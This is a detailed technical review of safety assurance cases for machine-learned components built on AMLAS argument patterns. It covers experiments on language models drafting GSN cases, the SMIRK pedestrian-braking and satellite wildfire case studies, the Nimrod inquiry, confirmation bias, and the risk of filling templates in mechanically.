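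Rerunning a goal does not test whether its evidence is good. The code that Sorokin and colleagues print for OpenSBT stores the failing scenarios and then records the claim without checking how many failures it found. A car that failed in hundreds of scenarios would get the same entry as one that failed in two. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish whether individual claims are valid, and suggest adding confidence scores. Users also have to write the Datalog by hand. The method covers only goals and strategies, so it would lose the contexts, justifications and assurance claim points of an AMLAS pattern.

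Other research uses models of the system for the same purpose. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2022) generate assurance cases from models because each design change can require new claims or a review of existing ones. *ACCESS* (2024) adds evaluation with data from the running system, in a case study of an autonomous underwater vehicle. A similar approach could supply evidence for G6.4, the claim that a through-life process manages violations of deployment assumptions.

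### Language models as authors

Tables and design models do not contain the reasoning that belongs in J5.1. A language model can write this kind of text, and it does not need the project's documents to be in a fixed format. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could fill in GSN patterns.

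They first turned each pattern into a list of logical statements, called predicates. In their encoding, part of the fragment above would be:

- `Goal(G5.1, The model satisfies {requirement})`
- `HasPlaceholder(G5.1)`
- `HasMultiplicity(SA, [G5.1], 1 of *)`

The prompt contained this list and asked for a finished assurance case as an indented outline. The researchers varied whether the prompt also included an explanation of GSN, facts about the system, or one worked example. They ran each combination five times on four systems, producing 320 assurance cases, and compared each case with one published by human experts.

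They used three measures, each of which equals 1 when the two texts are identical. Exact match compares the texts character by character, BLEU counts shared words and phrases, and semantic similarity compares the texts as vectors. Two of the researchers also rated how reasonable the cases were, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). The table gives GPT-4o's median scores with the most successful prompt, which included the system facts and the worked example but no explanation of GSN. The last column shows the average of the two raters' scores.

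| System | Exact match | BLEU | Semantic similarity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for drones | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| GPCA, an infusion pump | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Instant messaging server | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 2.7 |

When the models had no pattern or other help, no median score was higher than 0.23. They invented element types such as "Inference", and in one run GPT-4 Turbo used the letter S for both strategies and solutions.

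When the models were given a pattern, the main difficulty was working out how many copies to make where it allowed "one or more". As a result, in one comparison, GPT-4o produced 42 elements for BlueROV2 and GPT-4 Turbo produced 18, while the experts' case has 24. GPT-4o also wrote support for two branches that the experts had deliberately left undeveloped. The equivalent in an AMLAS case would be an argument for G5.6 when nobody had compared the two computers. Both models sometimes duplicated goals or left pattern marks in the finished case.

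#### How close the experiments come to AMLAS

None of the six patterns in the study is an AMLAS stage pattern. The closest is Ward and Habli's (2020) pattern for arguing that a machine-learned component is interpretable enough, applied to a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease. Habli also co-wrote the AMLAS guidance.

Odu and colleagues used this pattern as the worked example in their main experiments. In other runs, they rotated the examples so that the retinal system became a test case. GPT-4o then scored about 0.6 for semantic similarity and between 0.27 and 0.35 for exact match, well below its results for ACAS Xu. The pattern has 26 placeholders in 17 elements, while the ACAS Xu pattern has 10 in 22. The AMLAS verification pattern has placeholders in 12 of its 18 elements, so it may be similarly difficult.

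*LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automatically reviewing GSN cases, cites two later publications by Odu and colleagues. One concerns safety cases for Baidu Apollo, an autonomous driving platform, and the other presents SmartGSN, an online tool for managing assurance cases semi-automatically.

GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are now far behind the best models, so their scores are a poor guide to what a team could achieve today. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra. A newer model might well count branches correctly, but the measures would have the same weaknesses whichever model was tested.

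### What the similarity scores measure

A high score can come mostly from copying the pattern's own text. In one experiment, GPT-4o received the ACAS Xu pattern with no facts about the system, no explanation of GSN and no worked example. Its median exact match was 0.82, higher than the 0.77 it achieved with the facts and the example. Twelve of the pattern's 22 elements have no placeholder, and several others can be filled in with little more than the system's name. The researchers had completed part of the reference case themselves by replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu".

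Facts about the system mattered much more for the infusion pump, whose pattern has 21 placeholders. Adding them to a prompt that already had the explanation of GSN and the worked example raised GPT-4o's semantic similarity from 0.37 to 0.81.

The scores also differ from the human ratings. The BlueROV2 cases had an exact match score of 0.80 and the messaging cases only 0.10, yet the raters found the two about equally reasonable. A model can make a sensible argument that differs from the published one, and the similarity measures give it a lower score for that difference.

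The published cases came out before the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have been trained on them and performed better as a result. Odu and colleagues encoded the patterns as predicates partly to give the models something unfamiliar, but a model could still reproduce a finished case from its training data.

For safety, the most serious limitation is that none of the three measures involves opening the evidence. In the pedestrian example, the detector found 1,896 of 2,000 people, which satisfies the 93% limit in PRES. If a language model wrote 1,796 instead, the detection rate would be 89.8%, which fails the limit, but the text would differ from the correct version by only one character and its similarity would hardly change.

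The human ratings do not fill this gap, because the raters judged whether the content was plausible and useful. Odu and colleagues conclude that language models are suitable for first drafts, which human experts should then correct. Researchers could test whether a model can do more by giving it a file of results that miss the required limit and recording whether it leaves G5.5 open or writes that the requirement is satisfied.

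## What published AMLAS safety cases filled in, changed and left open

SMIRK is an automatic braking system that stops a car for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. A group of Swedish companies and research institutes built it so that others could study a complete safety case along with its code and data. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present the case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and they believe it is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its authors. They filled in all six patterns from the 2021 guidance and printed the argument in an appendix.

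SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLO detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects anything unfamiliar. This check, which the team calls a safety cage, is meant to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian.

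The operating environment is deliberately simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, Borg and colleagues found that the safety case became large.

### How SMIRK filled the six patterns

| Stage | What filled the main gaps | Justification or assumption | Change to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The rural road, and two hazards in place of allocated requirements | A1.1 relies on a hazard analysis workshop | None |
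| 2. Requirements | Two ML safety requirements, refined into six for performance and four for robustness | J2.2: workshops across the partner organisations validated them | An extra goal for rejecting unfamiliar input, so later goals have new numbers |
| 3. Data | Twenty data requirements and three sets of simulated images | An analysis of the people and objects that the simulator offers | None to the claims |
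| 4. Learning | The YOLO detector and its training log | J4.1 cites the internal test results | No goal for the development process |
| 5. Verification | Images of people and shapes that the developers had not used | J5.1: formal methods are too immature for a model this complex | No formal leg, and one copy for all the requirements |
| 6. Deployment | 38 driving scenarios | J6.1: the scenarios come from an analysis of the operating environment | No goal for how well the simulator represents reality |

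Two justifications in SMIRK do not give the explanations AMLAS calls for. J2.1 should explain how the team translated the allocated requirements into ML safety requirements, but in SMIRK it covers the earlier step, in which the hazard analysis allocated requirements to the component. J4.1 should explain why the internal test results are good enough, but in SMIRK it only refers to those results.

The extra goal in Stage 2 is the claim that the component rejects input unlike its training data. The evidence cited for it is a description of the safety cage's architecture, which shows only that the cage exists. Showing that the cage works requires test results, which the team had and could have cited there.

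#### Where the limits came from

The allocated safety requirements [E] should set the standard the component must meet. SMIRK's entry for [E] lists two hazards, a missed pedestrian and ghost braking, and rates each one's severity and how easily the driver could intervene. It contains no numbers, so the first limits appear in the ML safety requirements [H].

SMIRK's main performance requirement, to identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy, came from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated the figure empirically, in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Those tests could show that the detector reaches 93%, but not that a car with such a detector is safe enough. The four-second limit has better support because the team compared it with braking distances at different speeds.

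The team obtained the validation results [J] through a Fagan inspection, a formal review in which each reviewer studies a document alone before the group meets to compare findings. Reviewers from the partner organisations found that two robustness requirements were missing, one for pedestrians of different sizes and one for pedestrians of different appearance, and both turned out to matter in the tests.

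#### Three people in the training data

The simulator offers eight human figures. Borg and colleagues put three in the development data, two in the internal test data and three in the verification data, so that no figure appeared in more than one set. As a result, the detector was trained on only three figures.

One data requirement is that the data include every type of pedestrian in the operating environment. The only child and the only construction worker were both in the verification data, so the development data alone does not meet this requirement, although the three sets together do. The team could have avoided the ambiguity by stating which sets the requirement applied to.

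Another requirement is to include images that reflect system failures. The data generation log describes people and shapes moving at various speeds, angles and distances, but no images with simulated failures, so there is no visible evidence that this requirement was met.

The verification set's 208,884 images come from 1,848 simulated walks by three figures and 40 runs with two shapes, a cube and a pyramid. The evidence that SMIRK will not brake for the wrong object therefore depends heavily on those two shapes.

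### What the SMIRK test results support

The table gives the results on the verification data for the four performance requirements that concern detection rates.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
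| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two requirements concern position and speed. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50. The slowest detection in the system tests took 51.6 milliseconds, a rate of about 19 images per second, and the requirement was 10.

The detector meets the limit on false positives only with the safety cage. Alone, it produces twice the permitted number. The safety case lists only the detector as the model, [V], so the performance goal is false for the model it refers to. Listing both the detector and cage networks under [V] would correct this.

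The cage makes the fourth result worse. As written, the requirement is that the component misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame in 99% of five-frame sequences, which allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences. Borg and colleagues test against 3% instead and do not explain the difference. If 1% is correct, neither version of the component meets all the requirements, because the detector alone fails on false positives and the detector with the cage fails on repeated misses.

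#### The construction worker

Borg and colleagues' published counts show that adding the safety cage caused 2,762 more missed detections, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 were in images of men, and the only man in the verification data is the construction worker. Borg and colleagues, however, name children as the most troublesome group and show that the component still meets its requirements for them.

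Judging by the counts, the component missed the worker in about 9% of the images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. The overall miss rate was lower, at 3.2%, because the component rarely missed the other two figures. Neither network had seen a construction worker in training, so the unfamiliar clothing may have led the cage to treat the worker as something other than a pedestrian.

If the cage wrongly rejects a person once, its policy also keeps that person rejected in all later frames, so the car would not brake for them at all. SMIRK did brake in all eight system tests with the worker (four scenarios, each repeated with small random changes), but eight runs are too few to rule out a problem of this size.

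The component was also weak at detecting partly visible pedestrians. With the cage, it found 78% of those at the edge of the image. The robustness requirements have no pass mark of their own, so this result could not violate them. Borg and colleagues record the weakness in the erroneous behaviour log [DD]. The log also lists distant children and the cage's poor performance at close range, but not the worker.

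#### Verification and deployment

The claim in G5.2 that verification was independent is well supported, because engineers from one company led the testing and another company had led the development. A single copy of the verification argument covers all ten performance and robustness requirements, whereas AMLAS would have a separate copy for each. With separate copies, the team would have needed a specific result for "irrespective of appearance" and might have noticed the worker.

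Borg and colleagues cite the verification log to support G5.6, the claim that the test platform represents the operational one. The log describes the tests and who ran them, but does not compare the platforms. This omission matters little for SMIRK, because the simulator is both the test platform and the only place the system will ever operate. Anyone adapting the case for a real car would have to add the comparison and restore the missing Stage 6 goal about the simulator.

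For Stage 6, the team reduced 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios to 25 that cover every pair of conditions, such as a fast car with a child. The team also added 13 scenarios with shapes. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. It hit the pedestrian twice, once at almost full speed because the person was running towards the car from 20 metres away. Both runs count as passes because the safety requirement is only to start braking.

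The deployment argument also has goals for detecting and responding to errors. Both rely on the safety cage, and the response to a suspected error is to leave the driver in control. This is sensible for ghost braking, but it gives no protection when the cage rejects a real pedestrian. The goal for observed behaviour in operation has no evidence because SMIRK has never been in service.

### The three lessons from SMIRK

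#### Negative examples from a simulator

A pedestrian detector needs examples of things that are not pedestrians. Photographs of real roads contain many, such as bins, posts and animals. A simulator shows only what someone has added, and the only natural variation in SMIRK's scenes was in the clouds.

Just under 2% of the development images had no pedestrian, and about one in nine of those showed a cylinder. Borg and colleagues found the cylinders essential for teaching the detector to tell people from simple shapes. They regard it as an open question how to specify requirements for negative examples in simulated data. For an AMLAS case, that question belongs under G3.2, the claim that the data requirements are sufficient.

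#### Evaluating object detection

The team spent a long time agreeing on what its test results meant. It counted a detection as correct if the overlap (IoU) was at least 0.5, so a box that overlapped a real pedestrian with an IoU of 0.4 was a false positive, even though braking would have been the right response.

True negatives also have no meaningful count, because every empty part of every image would be one. Without that count, the team could not calculate the usual false positive rate, so it used false positives per image instead. It reserved the term "ghost braking" for errors by the whole system. Borg and colleagues recommend internal training so that everyone on a project interprets these numbers the same way.

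#### Choosing the best model

Training produces a series of models, and a fitness function scores each one so that the software can keep the best. YOLO's default function gives 10% of the weight to average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 (AP50) and 90% to the mean over ten increasingly strict thresholds (AP50–95). The SMIRK team used only AP50, because a simpler measure is easier to interpret.

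This choice can change which model goes into the car, as two invented candidates show.

| Candidate | AP50 | AP50–95 | Default score | SMIRK's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.729 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.817 | 0.97 |

The default function selects B, which draws tighter boxes, while SMIRK's function selects A, which does better when a rough box is enough. A may well be the better choice for emergency braking, but choosing it is a safety decision that someone should justify. Borg and colleagues explain the choice among their lessons, but the training log [U] printed in the safety case does not record it, so a reviewer who followed the argument for model learning to its evidence would miss it.

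### The wildfire alert case

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a neural network that detects fires from small satellites. Two of the four authors work at the University of York and two at Craft Prospect, a space company. The network marks burning areas in each image, and the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground ahead of its other data. York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* describes the use of AMLAS for this kind of onboard fire detection and for detecting burnt areas.

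The system analysis identified two hazards, that emergency services miss a fire or that they respond to a false one. It led to four system requirements. One of them, to report a fire within three hours, depends on how often a satellite passes overhead, so the team did not allocate it to the ML component. The other three became limits for the model:

- The marked area extends less than 6 pixels, or 180 metres, beyond the real fire.
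- The model identifies 95% of real fires above a set intensity.
- The model reports at most 52 false fires a month.

A fourth requirement is that the model meets these limits across different types of land, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons.

The limits have a clearer origin than SMIRK's. The team took two of them from FIRMS, NASA's existing fire alert service, so that the new system would be no worse than current practice. FIRMS produces 52 false alerts in an average month for the whole United States, but the satellites were to cover only Oregon, so the limit would allow as many false alerts in one state as FIRMS produces nationwide.

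#### A weakness that passed through Stage 3

The team trained the network on satellite images of South America that were labelled by an automatic method. The team knew this method might label intense heat in cities as fire. In the Stage 3 data evaluation, the team accepted a small amount of label error as normal for a large dataset.

In Stage 5, a separate organisation collected verification images from five regions, including greater Tokyo to represent cities. Every urban image failed, and each had many false detections. The label errors may have caused this, although Hawkins and colleagues do not draw that connection. One other image failed because the marked area was in the wrong place, and the team could not explain why.

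The team responded by documenting urban areas as a limitation of use. That is reasonable, but the argument has to change too. The fourth requirement still covers urban land, so the claim that the model satisfies it is false as written. The team would need to remove urban land from the requirement and from the description of the operating environment, then confirm that the system's engineers accept an alert service that does not work in cities.

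#### How the wildfire team counted errors

On 1,000 internal test images, the team found eight missed fires and no false positives. Both counts depend on thresholds the team chose after looking at the scores. An image counted as a false positive only if the overlap for the area without fire fell below 0.99. On an image of 48 by 48 pixels, the model could mark 23 pixels of safe ground as burning, about two hectares, without the overlap falling below 0.99. The system's scope includes fires of one to four pixels, so an uncounted false alert could be larger than many of the fires the system is meant to find.

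The figure for missed fires has a similar problem. The team concluded that the model found 99.2% of fires, but it divided the eight misses by all 1,000 images, which is the kind of detail J4.1 is meant to explain. If only 100 of the images contained a fire, the model would have found 92% of them, below the 95% minimum.

The integration tests used real satellite images of Oregon, with hardware running in a simulated environment. FIRMS could not serve as a reference because its satellites had passed over at different times, so the team judged the images by eye under three sets of rules. They counted seven missed fires and 96 false detections under the strictest rules, and none of either under the most generous. Hawkins and colleagues say that the strict result marginally missed the limit of 52 false detections a month, although 96 is almost twice that limit. They do not say what period the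 tests represent, so any comparison with a monthly limit is uncertain.

Paterson and colleagues write that this project applied AMLAS "in full". The project carried out activities from all six stages, but Hawkins and colleagues published arguments only for the first five. They left the deployment argument for later because the component had not yet gone into orbit.

### Reinforcement learning and the AI Clinician

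Paterson and colleagues report that Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, while the AMLAS patterns assume a model that learns from labelled examples.

Verifiers cannot count how often a model recommends the wrong dose, as they can count a road sign detector's errors against correct labels, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have responded to a different dose. This made the first two AMLAS stages the hardest. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatment scenarios were unsafe, then work out how the model's recommendations could contribute to them. They turned the results into specific requirements and constraints, some of which applied during training.

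Imrie and colleagues address the same difficulty in AMLAS-RL, their adaptation for reinforcement learning. They leave Stage 1 unchanged. In Stage 2, they observe that a single action is hard to call safe or unsafe because the outcome depends on the whole sequence of actions. The requirements for the model therefore overlap with those for the system.

In the delivery vehicle example, the model controls everything the vehicle does, so the safety case uses the system requirements without translating them. Translation also forces a team to decide what each requirement means, even when G2.3, the claim that the translation is valid, looks trivially true. For example, the team tested a per-mission limit on time in unsafe zones against an average, a mistake they might have avoided by restating the limit in measurable terms.

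Stage 3 changes the most. Imrie and colleagues apply the four data properties mainly to the simulator and the training process:

| Property | Meaning for labelled data | Meaning for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Samples match the operating environment | Simulated inputs match those of the deployed system |
| Completeness | Samples cover the environment | The simulator covers the environment |
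| Accuracy | Labels are correct | The simulator reproduces real-world dynamics |
| Balance | Classes have suitable numbers of samples | Training explores new situations and revisits old ones where needed |

The plans that replace data sets [N], [O] and [P] describe only what should happen, so the argument also needs a record of the situations the model encountered in training. Without one, a reviewer could approve a plan for broad exploration and never learn that the model spent most of its training in a few easy situations.

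### The cases side by side

| Case | Stages instantiated | Changes to the patterns | Claims left undeveloped | Who reviewed the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | All six | Extra goal for unfamiliar input; no formal verification, development-process goal or simulator goal; one verification copy | Behaviour in operation; comparison of test and operational platforms | The partner organisations inspected the requirements and data specifications; the paper had peer review |
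| Wildfire alerts | Arguments for Stages 1 to 5; integration tests for Stage 6 | Testing only | The whole deployment argument; performance in urban areas | The paper had peer review |
| AI Clinician | Paterson and colleagues describe work in Stages 1, 2 and 4 | Unsafe treatment scenarios as the basis for requirements | None listed by Paterson and colleagues | Clinicians, developers and safety engineers built it together |
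| AMLAS-RL vehicle | A worked example of the adapted process | Plans replace data sets; no translation of requirements | Claims reopened after the targeted tests failed | Its authors, all at York |

None of these cases compares a project that used the patterns with one that did not. SMIRK shows that a team outside York could follow the method, and the wildfire case shows that independent verification can expose a serious limitation. Neither can show that the patterns made the component safer, because a careful team might have found the same problems without them. The cases are also a small and favourable sample, written by people who chose to use AMLAS and publish the result.

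Paterson and colleagues are evaluating the method through further case studies, which they expect to give qualitative insights into how feasible it is and how clear the resulting safety cases are. A direct test would be to give several teams the same component with known faults, such as a detector that misses construction workers, and let only half the teams use the patterns. Independent reviewers could then count how many faults they could find from each team's argument.

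## When a template is filled in mechanically

A team fills in a pattern mechanically when it replaces every placeholder and attaches a document to every solution, but the documents do not support the claims above them. The resulting argument can pass every mechanical check in the pedestrian example, because no curly brackets remain, every reference works and the number of branches is right. To find the fault, someone has to compare the contents of a document with the wording of the goal it is meant to support.

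### Four forms of the failure

Suppose a company takes the pedestrian detector's safety case and adapts it for a driverless forklift truck in a warehouse. Its engineers go through the diagrams, changing names and version numbers. (The example is invented.)

In J2.2, the engineers should explain why their method of validating the requirements was good enough. Instead, they write that the method is appropriate for the ML safety requirements, which only restates the claim.

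G5.2 is the claim that verification was independent of development. The engineers support it with a "Verification Independence Report" that contains an organisation chart with two departments. The title matches the goal, but nothing in the report shows who could open the verification images. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the judge Haddon-Cave repeats a similar example from Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers who introduced safety case patterns. In Kelly's example, a GSN goal states that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and is supported by a reference to the hazard log, although the real argument for mitigation is less straightforward.

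The engineers also keep the branch for LIGHT, the lighting requirement. It covers sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting, and the old tests still show a pass in all four. But the warehouse has strip lights and dark aisles between the racks. The branch is true and has good evidence, but it doesn't apply to the forklift's environment, so it makes the robustness claim G2.5 look better supported than it is.

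Finally, a forklift can block its own camera when it raises a load. The car had no load, so the old safety case does not mention this hazard. It can be recorded in the system description [C], the hazard analysis behind A1.1 and a new robustness requirement, but no AMLAS pattern has an element for it, so there is no empty box to show that it is missing. This form is the hardest to detect because a reviewer can read every element in the diagram and find nothing wrong.

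Carelessness is not the only cause. Paterson and colleagues gave reasons for choosing MLR1, and it still does not imply SR1.

### Two versions of J5.1

In J5.1, the team explains why its verification methods are sufficient for one requirement. For the original pedestrian detector and LIGHT, an empty version could read:

*The team verified LIGHT by testing. Testing is a recognised method for machine learning components, and experienced staff carried it out in accordance with AMLAS. The verification approach is therefore sufficient.*

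A substantive version, with invented details, could read:

*LIGHT applies in four lighting conditions, so the team tests each one separately, on frames from 1,000 approaches with a person in the crossing zone. If the detector finds 95% of these people, the sample is large enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above the 93% limit. None of the four conditions includes dusk, so the team also darkens 1,000 daylight frames in 20 steps. Darkened frames lack the noise of a real camera in low light, so the team compares them with 200 real frames taken at dusk. It rejected a formal proof because the available tool cannot analyse a network as large as PedNet 4.1. Neither kind of test covers glare from oncoming headlights, which the team has reported to the system's engineers.*

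Changing the name of the requirement is a simple way to tell the two versions apart. The empty version would read just as well for POSE or for another company's product, and it would still be true if the team had tested only ten frames, because its only reasons concern the process and the staff. In *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez make the general point that an argument from compliance with a process cannot ensure that the evidence is sufficient to support the claim.

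The substantive version gives a reviewer something to disagree with. For example, LIGHT includes PRES's limit on false reports, and the team can measure them only on frames where the zone is empty. The text describes no such frames, so the reviewer can ask for them. The empty version has the same gap, but nobody could find it by reading.

Detail doesn't prove that the team did the work, though. A language model could write the longer paragraph even if the team had never filmed at dusk, so the reviewer still has to check the verification log for the 200 frames.

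### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known example of an empty safety case comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a hot pipe, a danger created by design changes decades earlier. Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

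BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had compiled a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. In his executive summary, which a training company has reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concludes that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

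According to the summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the work. H73, the fatal hazard, was both open and unclassified. The ministry's team later wrongly classed it as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

"Open" had the same function as the undeveloped diamond in GSN, and it was accurate for H73. The harm came when people accepted the case while H73 was still marked "Open", and then changed the label without adequate analysis. An AMLAS team would repeat the error if it removed the diamond from G5.6 because Stage 6 was about to start, before anyone had compared the two computers.

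Haddon-Cave's criticism extends to military safety cases in general. His 2017 speech lists twelve shortcomings, including a repetitive, mechanical format that turned the work into "a secretarial exercise". Secretaries at consultancies had prepared some of the documents. He also warns that a GSN diagram that starts from the goal of proving a system safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and says he has seen diagrams yards long whose complexity gave false comfort.

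The Nimrod safety case is weak evidence against patterns in particular. It covered an aircraft that had already flown for over 30 years, and Haddon-Cave attributes much of the failure to a belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" and to years of cuts and reorganisation. These problems could have damaged any method of assurance. An inquiry into a crash also cannot show how many hazards other safety cases have caught. Haddon-Cave still regards properly used safety cases as "invaluable".

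### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), has made it a central objection to safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls her probably the most high-profile critic of the approach and notes that her concerns closely match Haddon-Cave's. On the System Safety Mailing List in 2014, Andrew Rae paraphrased her as suggesting that a safety case also leads the regulator into the same mindset as the people who present the evidence, when the regulator should be their adversary.

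The AMLAS patterns are open to this objection because every goal in them is a claim of success. G5.5 is the claim that the test results show the model satisfies its requirement, and the pattern has a place under it for a supporting results file but none for contrary results. The 2021 guidance partly compensates with the erroneous behaviour log [DD], in which the team must list the errors it expects.

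The order of work can make the bias worse. In AMLAS, the team fills in the pattern as the last activity of each stage, when it already has its evidence. *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, warns against the "apologetic" safety case, in which a team starts from existing documents and builds the best argument those documents allow. A team can avoid the problem by writing out the goals at the start of the stage and deciding what evidence would satisfy each one.

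Writers on safety cases disagree about how much weight the objection deserves. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a safety case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom also worked on AMLAS, call the risk credible but reject some other criticisms as based on false premises. Wilkinson, reviewing a paper by Leveson, says it contains useful reminders of the limits of safety cases but does not show that they don't work, and complains that Nimrod takes up too much of the discussion. On the mailing list, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace do not suffer badly from the same bias.

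Ladkin's question is fair, because people who want approval may favour supporting evidence under any scheme. The bias therefore counts against safety cases only if safety cases make it worse than the alternatives do.

One possible remedy is to focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" for this reason. According to the UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

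### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. Two of the researchers read each case independently, marked every inference they thought unsound, and then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
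| Reduced vertical separation between aircraft in Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Air-traffic management for the whole of European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In the case on aircraft separation, some of the evidence matches its goal only on the surface. The goal is that there is sufficient direct evidence that the design of flight-crew training is valid. Four premises support it, but three of them state only that someone has specified various parts of the training programme, which doesn't show that the specifications are any good. SMIRK's safety case has the same fault where it cites a description of the safety cage as evidence that the cage works.

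The airspace case divides its safety claim by region but does not cover the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighboring regions. An AMLAS argument can fail in the same way if it has separate branches for fog and glare but no test with both.

Greenwell and colleagues later compiled 33 fallacies in eight categories. "Circular argument" fits the forklift team's J2.2, and "irrelevant premise" fits its branch for street lighting. Leaving G5.8 unsupported is an "oversimplification", which means citing results from a model without showing that the model corresponds to the real system. Greenwell and colleagues also advise reviewers of an argument that follows an accepted pattern to check that its author instantiated the pattern properly and left out no evidence.

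All but one of the 16 instances of "using the wrong reasons" in the aircraft-separation case repeat a single inference, so its 29 fallacies amount to about 15 distinct ones. Two of the three cases were preliminary. The two cases with GSN diagrams did worse than the one in plain text, but three cases from different industries are not enough to establish that the notation was the cause. The study examined only the form of the arguments, so it did not assess whether the systems were safe.

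### The case for patterns

A team without a pattern will probably copy an old safety case, as the forklift company did. Paterson and colleagues expect such reuse, because writing a safety argument takes considerable effort and copying spreads good practice. They also warn that reusing arguments inappropriately can have dangerous outcomes, and they offer patterns to address that danger. If the forklift team had started from the blank AMLAS patterns, street lighting would not have been in the diagram to begin with.

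Patterns also address another criticism of safety cases, the lack of guidance on constructing effective arguments, which *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists among the main published complaints. Because a pattern is public, a reader can compare a finished case with it and see what is missing. For example, SMIRK's safety case turns out to have no goal for how well the simulator represents reality.

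A shared pattern also carries a risk that separate arguments do not, because every team that relies on it may miss the same hazard if the pattern lacks a prompt for it.

Whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends partly on how much thinking the template leaves to its user. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote autonomous-systems templates for Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, describe two extremes. One resembles the legal template for a will, where the thinking is complete and the user supplies the details. The other resembles a blank Microsoft Word template, which handles some standard matters and leaves the hard thinking to the user. They want theirs to be scaffolding, with a discussion of the issues beside each diagram. The military manual is stricter and deliberately omits any template that people could fill in "with minimal critical analysis".

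A team can fill in the contexts and solutions of an AMLAS argument pattern mechanically, but the justifications and undeveloped goals need original argument.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that people could ask whether any safety activity is effective and worth its cost, and that for most activities nobody has answered the question. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would mark fallacious safety arguments, some with the taxonomy and some without. A similar design would suit a study of argument patterns.

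### Safeguards and how they fail

Each of the four safeguards below works against some forms of mechanical filling better than others.

| Safeguard | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory justifications | A choice that nobody thought about, such as a deleted verification leg | A hazard that involves no choice in the diagram |
| Confidence arguments | A report cited for its title | A missing element, because there is nothing to attach the argument to |
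| Independent review | Restated claims and irrelevant branches | Faults in documents that the reviewer does not open |
| Defeaters | Relevant evidence that is weaker than it looks | Doubts that none of the participants think of |

#### Mandatory justifications

AMLAS requires text in J5.1, but this requirement cannot prevent a justification with no substance. A team could also require every justification to name a rejected alternative and a remaining gap. This would help until people learned to name alternatives that nobody had seriously considered.

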